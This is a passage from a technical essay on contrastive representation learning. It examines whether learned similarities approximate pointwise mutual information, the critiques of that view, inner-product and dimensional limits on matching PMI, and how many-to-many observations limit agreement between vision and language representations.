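The PMI and eigenvector accounts derive a learner's similarities from its co-occurrence law. Bizeul and colleagues doubt that a representation is useful because of these similarities. On their view, a learner mainly needs to recognize which observations share the same content, and its scores can be far from PMI without harm. Other experiments suggest that a network's architecture can matter more than how well the network minimizes its loss.

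### Shared content as the explanation

Bizeul and colleagues start from a model of how related observations arise, such as several altered copies of one photograph:

1. A hidden variable y fixes the content, for example a particular dog.
2. Each copy gets its own hidden variable z from a distribution p(z | y). This adds the style, such as the dog's position or the color of the light.
3. Each copy x then comes from p(x | z).

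If p(z | y) is a narrow bell curve, the z values of related copies form a tight cluster. A representation is an estimate of z from x. Fitting the whole model involves a term that pulls related copies toward the center of their cluster, and a reconstruction term that keeps vectors distinct enough for a decoder to rebuild each image. (A third term rewards uncertainty about z.)

Contrastive learners have no decoder, so they need another way to keep vectors apart. Bizeul and colleagues show that InfoNCE approximately optimizes a bound on the average of

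log p(z, z⁺) − log p(z) − log p(z⁺)

where z and z⁺ are the vectors of a positive pair. The first term pulls related vectors together. The other two average to twice the entropy of the vectors, which is high when they are spread out. The whole expression is the PMI of the two vectors, and its average is their mutual information. On this account, mutual information appears only because contrastive learners use entropy in place of reconstruction.

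They also think this substitution does damage. Entropy keeps different clusters apart, but it doesn't stop each cluster from shrinking to a point and losing its style information. To test this, they built SimVAE, which fits the full model with a decoder. The table shows how accurately a small network could classify images from each method's vectors:

| Method | MNIST (digits) | FashionMNIST (clothing) | CelebA (gender) | CIFAR-10 (photographs) |
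| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SimCLR | 97.2% | 74.9% | 93.7% | 67.4% |
| VICReg | 96.7% | 73.2% | 94.7% | 69.7% |
| β-VAE (a decoder, but no related copies) | 98.0% | 82.2% | 93.4% | 36.6% |
| SimVAE | 98.4% | 82.1% | 95.6% | 51.8% |

SimVAE also predicted hair color in CelebA better than the other methods, as expected if those methods discard style. But it did much worse than they did on CIFAR-10, and Bizeul and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of modeling natural images. The results are therefore decent evidence that contrastive learners lose style, but weaker evidence that the model explains why they work so well on photographs.

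The model also explains little about convergence. SimVAE's clustering term measures only how far copies lie from the center of their own cluster, so it doesn't determine the distances between clusters, which make up most of what a kernel contains. The model can explain why a network groups two copies of one dog photograph together, but not why two networks would both put dogs closer to wolves than to trucks.

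### When pairs never connect different images

Bizeul and colleagues argue more directly against PMI. Suppose each altered copy could have come from only one image. With N equally likely images, the PMI between an image and its own copies is log N, or 10.8 for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. The PMI between an image and copies of any other image is minus infinity. Cosine similarity cannot come close to these values yet works well in practice, which they take as a sign that useful representations don't depend on learning PMI.

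The reason given for assuming no overlap is that two altered images are almost never identical pixel for pixel. This does not rule out overlap, since two bell curves can overlap even though two draws from them never coincide exactly. However, Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases*, found that the actual overlap is very small. They trained a network to identify which of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images from the same class an altered copy came from, and it was right more than 99.5% of the time.

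They also constructed an example that shows why this matters. Each input is a list of 50 numbers, all 1 or −1, and its label depends on a weighted sum of the first 10. An alteration multiplies the last 40 by a random factor between 0 and 1. This looks ideal, because it disturbs only irrelevant numbers. But it never changes a sign, so every copy still reveals its original, and copies of different inputs never coincide. The results were:

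| Representation | Contrastive loss | Accuracy of a linear classifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good one, constructed by hand | 4.939 | 100% |
| Bad one, constructed by hand | 4.939 | 50% |
| Trained two-layer network | 5.039 | 74.1% |
| The same, with a penalty on large weights | 5.040 | 89.5% |
| Trained linear map | 5.134 | 99.5% |

The linear map had the worst loss of the three trained models but the best accuracy. Across two copies of an input, each relevant number has a correlation of 1 and each irrelevant number has a correlation of 0.75, so a linear learner favors the relevant numbers. A nonlinear learner can take the sign of every number, which raises all the correlations to 1 and leaves no reason to prefer the relevant ones.

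Saunshi and colleagues then prove a general version. If copies of different inputs never coincide and all inputs are equally likely, the loss doesn't depend on which input gets which vector. In the toy world, suppose both members of every pair show the same event, and a learner places the four events on a square in ring order. A linear classifier can separate events 1 and 2 from 3 and 4 perfectly. Swapping the vectors of events 2 and 3 leaves the loss unchanged, but the best linear classifier then gets only three of the four events right. With many inputs and few dimensions, for any balanced two-class task, some reassignment brings the best linear classifier's accuracy close to 50%, because linear classifiers can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible labelings. Guarantees based only on the pairs, the loss and the number of dimensions, including the eigenvector guarantee of HaoChen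 and colleagues, can't rule this out.

Real networks can fail this way too. Saunshi and colleagues added a few pixels to each CIFAR-10 image to identify it uniquely. A Vision Transformer and an MLP-Mixer reached much lower losses than a convolutional network (a ResNet), but their vectors were almost useless for classification. The ResNet ignored the extra pixels and still classified well. With SimCLR's usual alterations and no added pixels, the three architectures performed similarly. Even then, an adversarial training procedure and a small change to the ResNet could produce a low loss with poor accuracy.

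This weakens Huh and colleagues' use of SimCLR as an example of the learners they describe, but it doesn't contradict their PMI derivation, which assumes that any two events sometimes co-occur. Differences in PMI between images that almost never form a pair are hard to learn from data, so a network's architecture probably supplies much of the missing information. HaoChen and Ma (2022), in *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning*, show that a model with limited capacity recovers clusters that suit its architecture and ignores many others. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that when the sampled pairs fail a diversity condition, even unlimited data can't replace architectural constraints. So two networks could converge because their architectures favor the same solution, even if the data would allow many others.

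### Tighter bounds and worse representations

Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019) ran the best-known experiments against the information-theoretic view, in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*. They cut images of handwritten digits in half and trained one encoder on the top halves and another on the bottom halves, maximizing an estimate of the mutual information between their outputs. They then trained a linear classifier to identify the digit from the encoder's output for the top half. A linear classifier trained on raw pixels was right about 85% of the time.

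One experiment used encoders that are invertible by design. An invertible encoder loses no information, so the true mutual information stayed constant throughout training, yet accuracy improved. Another invertible encoder, trained specifically to make linear classification hard, did worse than raw pixels despite preserving all the information.

Another experiment varied the critic. A bilinear critic, which scores two vectors by xᵀWy, gave the best accuracy even though its bound was the loosest under one of the two estimators. A more flexible critic, a small neural network that took both vectors as input, gave a tighter bound, but the resulting representations were barely more accurate than raw pixels. A final experiment compared convolutional and fully connected encoders trained to the same value of the bound. The convolutional encoders were clearly more accurate, although both types reached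 about 94% when trained directly on the labels.

Tschannen and colleagues conclude that maximizing mutual information is not sufficient for good representations, and that the choice of encoder and critic matters a great deal. They suggest metric learning as a better explanation, in which the loss works because it puts related inputs closer together than unrelated ones. With a shared encoder and an inner-product critic, InfoNCE is identical, up to constants, to an older metric-learning loss.

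These are good objections to mutual information as an explanation, but much weaker objections to PMI as the optimum. Mutual information is a single number, the average of PMI, and a poor estimate of it doesn't show that the best critic differs from PMI. The flexible critic can also compute PMI from the two vectors by any function, so their inner product need not match it. A bilinear critic ties PMI much more closely to the geometry of the vectors, and it gave the better representation. The metric-learning explanation doesn't imply a different endpoint either, because the loss is identical and so has the same optimum.

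The comparison of encoders is a harder objection to answer. Two encoders can reach the same bound with different scores on individual pairs, so one may have been closer to PMI than the other. But Tschannen and colleagues didn't measure how close either was, and architecture remains the simpler explanation.

### Learning without negative pairs

Some successful methods use no negative examples. BYOL trains a network to predict the output of a slowly updated copy of itself, and VICReg adds loss terms that keep the coordinates varied and uncorrelated. Bizeul and colleagues argue that such methods outperform InfoNCE despite having no obvious relationship to PMI. In their table, VICReg beat SimCLR on two of the four datasets.

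In the limit of exact whitening, VICReg recovers eigenvectors of the normalized co-occurrence matrix. Its success is therefore evidence against a special role for PMI, but not against a role for co-occurrence statistics in general. BYOL is a harder case because its loss has no explicit term to prevent collapse.

### Training vectors on PMI directly

Baade and colleagues took the opposite approach and made the PMI between two masked views of an image, x and y, the training target. They estimate it one hidden patch at a time. A generative model removes noise from the patch twice, once given only y and once given both x and y. The reduction in error estimates how much information x adds about the patch beyond what y provides. A second network is trained so that adding the patch to y changes the inner product of its vectors for x and y by that amount. Over many patches, these changes add up to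 the PMI of the two views.

They tested it on a problem much like Saunshi and colleagues' identifying pixels, in which every patch of an image carried a watermark unique to that image. Classification collapsed with vectors from LeJEPA and DINOv3, a leading image learner from Meta, but the PMI-trained vectors remained useful. A PMI target can therefore avoid a serious failure, but neither LeJEPA nor DINOv3 was trained with InfoNCE, so the test doesn't separate the effect of the target from that of the generative model.

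The vectors also helped with image generation. Baade and colleagues scored generators by FID, which measures how much generated images differ statistically from real ones, so lower is better. A generator that used the vectors scored 2.18, compared with 2.36 for one that worked on pixels alone. It also used slightly less total computation, even counting the encoder's training.

However, their best results came from the weighted version of PMI, and training with the ordinary weighting failed numerically. In a smaller test, capping the weight on fine detail while staying fairly close to PMI gave an FID of 42.15. PMI was a useful starting point, but moving further from it by shifting more emphasis to coarse structure made the vectors more useful for this purpose, improving the FID to 35.09.

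### What would separate the two views

A decisive experiment would hold the architecture, data and positive pairs fixed and vary only how closely the learned kernel matches PMI. Synthetic data would be best because the true PMI table would be known. If PMI is what makes representations useful, performance on later tasks should improve as the kernel gets closer to it. If Bizeul and colleagues are right, performance should depend on how well the vectors cluster by content, and closeness to PMI should add little after controlling for clustering.

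The closest existing results are mixed. Uesaka and colleagues, whose downstream guarantee favors the PMI view, scored their weighted sets of vectors with either an ordinary inner product or a nonlinear kernel that can approximate PMI more closely. On their smaller training set, the nonlinear kernel did better at linear classification (68.23% accuracy against 67.40%) but slightly worse at classification without further training (27.04% against 27.25%). They did not measure how closely either model approximated PMI.

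The word-vector experiments of Karkada and colleagues come closer to the ideal test, because they used the same text and number of dimensions throughout. Vectors fitted directly to PMI solved far fewer analogies than vectors fitted to the bounded co-occurrence matrix. This is strong evidence that squared-error closeness to PMI is a poor measure of usefulness, but weaker evidence against PMI itself, because a measure of closeness that gave less weight to rare pairs could rank the same vectors differently.

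## Whether an inner product can equal PMI

The derivation of PMI assumes that the critic can give any score to any pair. A real contrastive learner computes its scores as inner products, which have constraints that a PMI table may not satisfy. With two encoders and enough dimensions, inner products can match any finite table, since f(a) can list the entries of row a and h(b) can pick out column b. But the convergence argument of Huh and colleagues uses one encoder for both members of a pair, which greatly restricts the tables that inner products can match.

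### Pairs that never occur together

If two items never occur together, their score has no finite target, as Dey and colleagues point out for word2vec, so training would keep lowering the score without reaching an optimum.

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) prove in *Approximation in Contrastive Representation Learning* that two large enough networks can still bring an InfoNCE-type loss as close to its minimum as desired, provided that the absolute value of PMI has a finite average over positive pairs. Pairs that never occur don't enter that average. But the guarantee covers the loss and not the kernel. Lowering the score of a pair that never occurs from −20 to −200 barely changes the loss, so two learners can have nearly the same loss and very different kernel entries for that pair.

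### Proposition F.1

A single encoder f can reproduce the PMI table exactly only if the table plus some constant C is positive semidefinite. That is, the sum of w_a w_b [PMI(a, b) + C] over all pairs must be nonnegative for any weights w, one per event. This condition is necessary because the sum would equal the squared length of the vector Σ w_a f(a).

Proposition F.1 of Huh and colleagues gives a sufficient condition. Suppose there are N events, and the PMI values between different events all lie between log ρ_min and log ρ_min + δ, with none above zero. Then a suitable C exists if every event z satisfies

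P(z | z) / P(z) ≥ e^(Nδ) ρ_min

The left side is the density ratio of an event with itself, called its self-ratio. The proof sets C to minus the smallest row average of the PMI table, so every row of the shifted table sums to at least zero. The condition keeps the off-diagonal entries at or below zero after the shift. Each diagonal entry is then at least as large as the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row, so the shifted table is positive semidefinite.

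In a large world, the proposition covers only kernels with almost no structure. It requires that no two different events occur together more often than chance, which rules out most of the associations that make a kernel interesting. The allowed spread δ also shrinks as the number of events N grows. An event's self-ratio can't exceed 1/P(z), and the most common event has a probability of at least 1/N, so δ can be at most log(N/ρ_min)/N. With 1,000 events and a ρ_min of 0.5, every density ratio between different events must lie between 0.500 and 0.504. If the events are equally likely, the distances between them then agree to within 0.1%.

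The condition is far from necessary. For law A, ρ_min is 0.48 and e^δ is 0.80/0.48, so the proposition requires a self-ratio of at least 3.70, and the toy world's is only 1.92. Yet adding any constant C of at least 0.132 to every entry of law A's PMI table makes the table positive semidefinite. With C = 0.132, the first row becomes 0.784, −0.091, −0.602 and −0.091, and the diagonal entry equals the sum of the absolute values of the others. So the method of proof works for law A. The stated inequality fails only because the last step of the proof treats every off-diagonal entry as if it were the lowest one.

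### The zero-sum condition

A sharper condition comes from separating the constant from the rest of the sum:

Σ w_a w_b [PMI(a, b) + C] = Σ w_a w_b PMI(a, b) + C (Σ w_a)²

If the weights sum to zero, the last term vanishes and C has no effect. A suitable constant can therefore exist only if Σ w_a w_b PMI(a, b) is non-negative for all weights that sum to zero. If the sum is strictly positive whenever the weights are not all zero, a large enough C always works. (In borderline cases, where it is exactly zero for some such weights, there may be no finite C.)

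The simplest zero-sum weights are 1 for event a, −1 for event b and 0 for the rest. They give

PMI(a, a) + PMI(b, b) − 2 PMI(a, b) ≥ 0

The left side is the squared distance between the two vectors. The marginal probabilities cancel, leaving P(a, a) P(b, b) ≥ P(a, b)². The probability that two events occur together therefore cannot exceed the geometric mean of the probabilities that each occurs with itself. Words can easily violate this condition. "Puerto" and "rico" occur together 1,159 times in the encyclopedia sample, and neither word is likely to occur next to itself nearly that often.

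*Law B* fails the test in the toy world. It gives a probability of 0.07 to an event with itself, 0.04 to each neighbor and 0.10 to the opposite event. The PMI values are 0.113, −0.446 and 0.470, so the squared distance between events 1 and 3 would have to be 2 × 0.113 − 2 × 0.470 = −0.713. Adding the same constant to every PMI value would not change this distance.

A learner would see law B if its positive pairs were consecutive moments in a world that stays at the same event with probability 0.28, moves to each neighbor with probability 0.16 and jumps to the opposite event with probability 0.40. The time window of Huh and colleagues also pairs each moment with itself. With a window of one step, this raises the joint probability of an event with itself to 0.13 and lowers that of an event with its opposite to 0.067, so the table passes. But if the world jumped to the opposite event with probability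 0.70, and stayed put or moved to either neighbor with probability 0.10 each, opposites would occur together too often even with these self-pairs.

Inner products can also fail to match PMI because two events occur together too rarely. Suppose law A gave opposites a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.03, and added the difference to the probability of each event paired with itself. The vectors would then have to form a figure with four sides of 1.44 and two diagonals of 2.30. But in a space of any dimension, two equal diagonals can be at most 2.03 when all four sides are 1.44. With the neighbors' probability fixed at 0.05, the failure begins once the opposites' probability drops below about 0.019.

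The logarithm causes this second kind of failure. In the modified law, the density ratio itself is positive semidefinite. *Contrastive Learning as Kernel Approximation* (2023) lists the exponential of PMI as an example of a positive semidefinite kernel. If PMI passes the zero-sum test, its exponential is positive semidefinite, but the converse is false.

### Too few dimensions

Even a table that passes the test may need more dimensions than a network has. Uesaka and colleagues prove that with d-dimensional vectors, the table of inner products plus a constant has rank at most d + 1, because the constant adds only one coordinate to each vector. This limit also applies to models with two encoders, such as CLIP. If the PMI table for some set of images and captions has a higher rank, at least one score must be wrong. Law A needs three dimensions, so a two-dimensional learner can't reproduce its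 buckled square.

Uesaka and colleagues conclude that an exact fit would need more dimensions than there are distinct instances in the data, which is infeasible. This is too pessimistic if the data have a simple hidden structure, as in the model of drifting topics that gives word vectors a low-rank PMI table. Li and colleagues give an example with K hidden classes. Each image x reveals its class, and each caption y depends on the image only through the class. Then

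PMI(x, y) = Σ_k P(k | x) log [P(k | y) / P(k)]

so K dimensions are enough, however many images and captions there are. The example has its own costs. It needs two different encoders, and its natural image encoder gives the same vector to every image in a class. The captions must also leave some doubt about the class, since otherwise P(k | y) is sometimes zero and PMI is again minus infinity.

Li and colleagues bound the loss when PMI's rank exceeds the number of dimensions, D. They split PMI into independent patterns, each with a strength σ_i, and prove that D dimensions can keep the loss to at most a constant times the sum of σ_i² over the omitted patterns. Reducing this bound tenfold takes about ten times as many dimensions if σ_i² falls as 1/i², and about three times as many if it falls as 1/i³.

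But the constant can be enormous. At a temperature of 1, it is αe^(2B)/2, where α is the largest density ratio and B is the largest score in absolute value. For law A in two dimensions, the bound is 0.099 and the actual excess loss is 0.0040. For a vocabulary that includes "puerto" and "rico", α is at least 22,800. If scores reach 10, the constant exceeds five trillion, so the theorem is of little use for such pairs.

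### Vectors of length 1

Many contrastive models give every vector a length of 1. Dividing the inner products by a low temperature τ makes up for their limited range, but with a single encoder every item has the same similarity to itself, 1/τ. An exact fit then requires every event to have the same self-PMI, log[P(a | a) / P(a)]. Law A meets this condition and can be fitted exactly at any temperature up to 1.28. But if two events are equally likely to recur and one is 100 times rarer than the other, their self-PMIs differ by 4.6, and vectors of length 1 can't reproduce both.

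Image training sets often avoid this problem because each photograph appears equally often. Bizeul and colleagues argue that when no altered copy could come from two images, a learner with cosine similarity does best by aligning the copies of each image and spreading the images apart. The average cosine between N different vectors can't be lower than −1/(N − 1), so with enough dimensions the best arrangement puts all images at equal distances from each other. The kernel then carries no information about which images are alike.

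Unit length matters much less with two encoders. Li and colleagues show that D + 2 dimensions are enough for cosine similarity to reproduce the scores of their D-dimensional approximation. One way is to scale all the vectors down and give each encoder an extra coordinate that brings its vectors up to length 1. The other encoder has zero in that coordinate, so the padding doesn't affect the scores. A single encoder can't use this trick, because the padding of a and b would multiply together.

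A learned temperature may not converge to a positive value. *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a result by Gui and colleagues on InfoNCE with an optimized temperature. If an ideal shared representation exists and the networks can express it, the minimizers have the same intrinsic dimension as that representation, and the temperature goes to zero. The range of possible scores then grows without limit. I'd expect the neighbors to stabilize, but the scores would not approach a fixed table of finite PMI values.

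### Weighted point sets

Uesaka and colleagues designed their weighted sets of vectors as a remedy for the rank limit. If an image has vectors v_i with weights w_i, and a caption has vectors v′_j with weights w′_j, their similarity is

Σ w_i w′_j k(v_i, v′_j)

where k is a nonlinear kernel, such as one that falls off with distance like a bell curve. This similarity is an inner product in a space of infinite dimension. They prove that it can approximate PMI to any accuracy on every pair, given enough points. The vectors need only as many dimensions as the hidden variables that link images to captions. The theorem assumes that these variables stay within a bounded region and that PMI changes smoothly with them. It therefore excludes pairs that never occur.

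In practice, they approximated the nonlinear kernel with random features, which made each item a single vector of 1,024 numbers at evaluation. The rank limit was therefore higher but still present. They also added an ordinary inner product to the similarity, because training with the nonlinear part alone was unstable. On their larger training set, average accuracy with a linear classifier was:

| Model | Accuracy |
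| --- | --- |
| CLIP | 77.89% |
| Point sets, inner product only | 78.61% |
| Point sets, nonlinear kernel only | 70.99% |
| Point sets, both | 79.08% |

More than half of the gain over CLIP remained without the nonlinear kernel. The similarity is then an ordinary inner product of two weighted sums, so the usual rank limit applies. The sums are not restricted to length 1, which may explain some of the improvement. On the smaller training set, requiring positive weights reduced accuracy, measured without further training, from 27.04% to 4.22%. A plausible reason is that the nonlinear kernel is never negative, so it needs negative weights to lower a score. These results are weak evidence that the rank limit hurts CLIP's performance.

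### What learners find instead

Learners with a single encoder and enough dimensions still converge when an exact fit is impossible, as Huh and colleagues expected. InfoNCE is a convex function of the scores, so the average of two score tables has a loss no higher than the average of their losses. The average of two positive semidefinite tables is also positive semidefinite. If two best kernels differed by more than a constant, their average would have a lower loss than either, which is impossible. All such learners with the same co-occurrence law therefore share one best kernel, up to a constant, even when it isn't PMI. The same argument works for vectors of length 1 at a fixed temperature.

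The best kernel can be calculated exactly for the ring:

| Probability of self, each neighbor, opposite | What PMI requires | Best single-encoder kernel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.12, 0.05, 0.03 (law A) | Buckled square, sides 1.32, diagonals 1.67 | The same |
| 0.14, 0.05, 0.01 | Sides 1.44, diagonals 2.30 (impossible) | Flat square, sides 1.52, diagonals 2.15 |
| 0.15, 0.05, 0 | Infinite diagonals | Flat square, sides 1.67, diagonals 2.35 |
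| 0.07, 0.04, 0.10 (law B) | Negative squared distance between opposites | Two points 1.23 apart, each shared by two opposite events |

In the third world, the PMI of opposites is minus infinity, but the best kernel gives them a finite value because pushing opposites further apart would also separate neighbors. Under law B, the representations from two modalities would match perfectly, but neither would distinguish event 1 from event 3.

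Agreement becomes more fragile if the loss fixes the constant. Binary NCE without an adjustable bias sets C to the log of the ratio of positives to negatives. Law A needs a C of at least 0.132, or about 1.14 positives per negative, and training sets usually contain at least as many negatives as positives. With fewer positives than that, the best kernel depends on the ratio:

| Positives to negatives | Distance between neighbors | Distance between opposites |
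| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 1 (exact PMI) | 1.32 | 1.67 |
| 1 to 1 | 1.29 | 1.61 |
| 1 to 5 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

These kernels differ in shape as well as size, so adding a constant or rescaling cannot make them equal. Two modalities that record the same world could therefore have different kernels because they were trained with different numbers of negatives. InfoNCE avoids this because it leaves the constant free, and an adjustable bias would do the same for binary NCE.

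Too few dimensions are a bigger threat to agreement. The average of two d-dimensional kernels usually needs more than d dimensions, so the convexity argument fails. In one dimension, the same ambiguity arises for contrastive learners of law A as for whitened ones, because the ring can be split into pairs of neighbors in two equally good ways.

The loss also affects which approximation is best. Li and colleagues show that the excess InfoNCE loss is the average KL divergence between an anchor's true distribution of partners and the distribution implied by the scores. Under law A, the flat square closest to PMI in squared error has sides of 1.18 and an excess loss of 0.0040. The square that minimizes InfoNCE has sides of 1.23 and an excess loss of 0.0032. Two low-dimensional learners with different losses can therefore differ even if each has a unique optimum. The squared-error optimum is unique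 when there is a gap in strength between the patterns it keeps and those it drops, much like the eigenvalue gap in the JEPA theorem. Li and colleagues bound the excess InfoNCE loss in low dimensions, but they don't prove that the best kernel for InfoNCE is unique.

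## What happens when observations are not bijective

The convergence argument of Huh and colleagues strictly holds only for bijective observations, which are rare in real data. For example, many photographs can share a short caption, and each can be captioned in many ways. The argument's step from one modality to another requires much less than a bijection, but it usually fails when the same observation could have come from different events.

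### What the argument can do without

The argument needs only that different events give different observations. A bijection also requires every possible measurement to correspond to some event, but this has no effect on PMI. The four toy events weigh 70, 5, 900 and 31 grams, and it makes no difference that none weighs 12 grams. Other theories, including the theorem of Balestriero and LeCun, make only the weaker assumption. Similarly, *The Loss Is Not Enough* places a few hidden variables inside a much larger data space without requiring them to fill it.

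The form of the observation doesn't matter either. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Back into Plato's Cave* that writing out each image as a list of pixel values creates a bijection between images and text. The PMI of two such lists would equal the PMI of the two images. They add that this preserves the information but loses the structure that makes each modality useful, so a real language model would probably learn little from the lists.

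Events don't have to be discrete for PMI to carry over. Suppose z is continuous and the observation x is a smooth, invertible function of it. Let J(z) be the factor by which this function stretches volume near z. Then

p(x) = p(z) / J(z)

p(x, x′) = p(z, z′) / [J(z) J(z′)]

The density ratio divides p(x, x′) by p(x) p(x′). The numerator and denominator both contain the factor 1 / [J(z) J(z′)], which cancels. For example, converting temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit makes every interval 1.8 times as wide. The joint density of two readings and the product of their separate densities both fall by a factor of 3.24, so PMI stays the same.

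A continuous world causes a problem elsewhere in the argument. Huh and colleagues use a time window that pairs each moment with itself, so a fixed share of positive pairs contains two identical values. Two independent draws from a continuous distribution almost never match exactly, so the density ratio of a value with itself would be infinite. To avoid this, the definition of co-occurrence would have to exclude pairs of a moment with itself.

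### Averaging over the possible events

Now suppose that several events can produce the same observation. If the two members of a pair have independent noise once their events are fixed, then

P(x, x′) = Σ P(z, z′) P(x | z) P(x′ | z′)

where the sum covers all pairs of events. By Bayes' rule, P(x | z) / P(x) equals P(z | x) / P(z). Dividing both sides by P(x) P(x′) therefore gives

r(x, x′) = Σ P(z | x) P(z′ | x′) r(z, z′)

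where r is the density ratio. The ratio of two observations is the average of the event ratios, weighted by how likely each event is given what was observed. If every observation identifies its event, only one term remains and the original result returns.

Suppose a language has one word for events 1 and 2, which are neighbors on the toy ring, and separate words for events 3 and 4. Event 3 is opposite event 1 and next to event 2, so its ratio with the shared word is (0.48 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.64. Event 4 gets the same value. The ratio of the shared word with itself is the average of 1.92, 0.80, 0.80 and 1.92, which is 1.36. Pictures still distinguish all four events:

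| Events | Ratio from pictures | Ratio from words | PMI from pictures | PMI from words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 1 | 1.92 | 1.36 | 0.652 | 0.307 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.80 | 1.36 | −0.223 | 0.307 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.48 | 0.64 | −0.734 | −0.446 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.80 | 0.64 | −0.223 | −0.446 |
| 3 and 3 | 1.92 | 1.92 | 0.652 | 0.652 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 | −0.223 | −0.223 |

The two kernels can't match. The word learner gives events 1 and 2 the same vector, so the distance between them is zero, while the picture learner places them 1.32 apart. Adding a constant to the word learner's kernel or rescaling it would still leave that distance at zero.

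The word learner still separates the shared word from events 3 and 4, and its values for events 3 and 4 are correct. But it can't represent event 3 as closer to event 2 than to event 1. It also makes event 3 more similar to event 4 than to the word for event 2, a distinction that doesn't exist in the world, where events 2 and 4 are both neighbors of event 3. The average PMI over positive pairs falls from 0.136 to 0.096 nats.

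Merging events is harmless only if they have the same ratio with every event, including themselves. The average then equals each of the values averaged, and an ideal picture learner wouldn't separate the events either. Two modalities that merge the same events would still agree perfectly, although neither kernel would contain the full ring.

Random errors distort the kernel differently than merges do. Suppose the language has four words, but a tenth of the time the learner receives one of the four at random. For two observations with independent errors, each ratio r becomes 0.81r + 0.19, so the three ratios change from 1.92, 0.80 and 0.48 to 1.75, 0.84 and 0.58. Their order is the same, so the events still form a ring. But the gap in PMI between an event and its neighbor is now 1.98 times the gap between a neighbor and the opposite event, up from 1.71, so no offset or rescaling restores the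 original kernel. Someone who knew the error rate could still calculate the original ratios, which is impossible after a merge.

### Detail that only one modality records

The viewpoint of a photograph can't be inferred from its caption, nor the caption's wording from the photograph. Balestriero and LeCun call such variation *nuisance* and allow a state of the world to have many observations that differ in it. This breaks the one-to-one correspondence without losing any information about the event.

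Observations don't have to be deterministic for the kernels to match. Suppose the toy pictures come in red or blue ink. Each picture still corresponds to one event, so if the ink colors of the two members of every pair are independent, the averaging formula returns the original event ratios. The red star and the blue star get the same vector, and the picture kernel still matches that of a language with four words.

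Ink becomes a problem if it tends to stay the same within a pair. Say the two colors are equally common and match in 80% of pairs, whatever the events are. Every ratio is then multiplied by 1.6 if the inks match and by 0.4 if they don't. A red star and a blue star get 1.92 × 0.4 = 0.768, and a red star and a red picture of the opposite event get 0.48 × 1.6 = 0.768. The learner now treats a change of ink as equivalent to moving to the opposite side of the ring. No word learner could reproduce this, because the words don't record ink. (Balestriero and LeCun prove a lower bound on the resulting misalignment for whitened learners.)

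Private detail, such as a photograph's viewpoint, adds distinctions to one kernel. Pairing photographs taken from independently chosen viewpoints removes viewpoint from the kernel. Missing information instead averages distinctions away, and no choice of pairs can restore a distinction missing from the captions. The nuisance model of Balestriero and LeCun still assumes that every observation determines its state, though they acknowledge that a caption "sees only part of a photograph".

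### The conjectured limit on agreement

Huh and colleagues raise the problem themselves, asking whether language can describe the experience of watching a total solar eclipse and how an image could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest, as a starting point for a more general hypothesis, that models will converge when their inputs carry enough information and the models have enough capacity. Otherwise, agreement would be capped by the mutual information between the inputs and by each model's capacity. They don't prove this or give a formula for converting bits of information into an alignment score.

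The toy world suggests that agreement between representations depends on which events a language confuses, as well as on how much information it conveys. A language that merges neighbors 1 and 2 and one that merges opposites 1 and 3 each convey 1.5 of the 2 bits needed to identify an event. Yet centered kernel alignment (CKA) between the word and picture kernels, which would be 1 for a perfect match, is 0.82 for the first language and 0.71 for the second. Mutual information might still set an upper limit on agreement.

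Huh and colleagues also doubt that a cap would necessarily matter in practice. CLIP's training explicitly favors information that images and captions share, but its representations still do very well on purely visual tasks.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" reports a preliminary test on the Densely Captioned Images dataset, whose photographs come with long descriptions. A language model, LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, was asked to summarize each description at several lengths while keeping as much important visual information as possible. The test measured neighbor overlap between vision models that saw the photographs and language models that read the summaries, averaged over all the models. Longer captions gave higher alignment, as the conjecture predicts, but length is an imperfect stand-in for information. A language model's vectors are averaged over all the words in a caption, so extra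 words could change the result even if they added nothing about the image.

In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) shortened detailed human-written captions to roughly 75%, 50%, 25% and 10% of their original length while keeping the images fixed. Alignment fell as the captions got shorter, but the ranking of model pairs stayed largely the same. Across 21 language models, the correlation between general-knowledge test scores and alignment with a vision model was 0.66 with full captions and 0.59 with the shortest. Even very short captions therefore seem to keep much of the information that matters for this comparison. In one example, the shortest caption still mentions a teddy bear, its hat, its bow and the dresser behind it, but leaves out the gray wall.

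Koepke and colleagues tested whether longer captions close the gap. On the 1,024 Wikipedia images that Huh and colleagues had used, richer captions raised CKA from 0.66 to 0.82 and the rank correlation between the two models' pairwise distances from 0.48 to 0.64. Both gains leveled off by about 250 words. On ImageNet photographs with captions of up to 500 words, the rank correlation reached only 51–58% of its level between vision models.

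Koepke and colleagues conclude that short captions limit agreement by leaving out information, but that the remaining gap comes from a difference in how the two kinds of model organize what they represent. The plateau is good evidence that longer captions of this kind won't close the gap, but weaker evidence that no information is missing, because a 500-word caption could still leave out the textures and exact shapes that determine which photographs a vision model represents as similar.

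Another experiment relaxed the one-to-one pairing directly, using a dataset with 11 generated captions for each real image and 12 generated images for each text prompt. Neighbor overlap fell as the number of captions or images grew. But a modified score, which used a fixed radius around each item and grouped observations with the same source, stayed stable. At least part of the drop therefore comes from how the usual score handles many-to-many data, not from a change in how well the representations agree.

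### What learners can still recover

Recent work on identifiability, or which hidden variables observed data can determine, is more precise than the conjectured cap. Jiao, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Aware Identifiability*, group all states that produce the same distribution of observations. A task is solvable from the observations only if all the states in each group have the same correct answer. Otherwise, more observations of the same kind don't help. Someone who hears the shared word for events 1 and 2 a thousand times still has only an even chance of guessing which one occurred.

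A different kind of observation can help. A second language with one word for events 2 and 3 would distinguish event 1 from event 2, and the two languages together would identify all four events. Random errors are less serious by this standard, because each event still has its own distribution of words, so repeated observations of the same event would eventually reveal which event it was.

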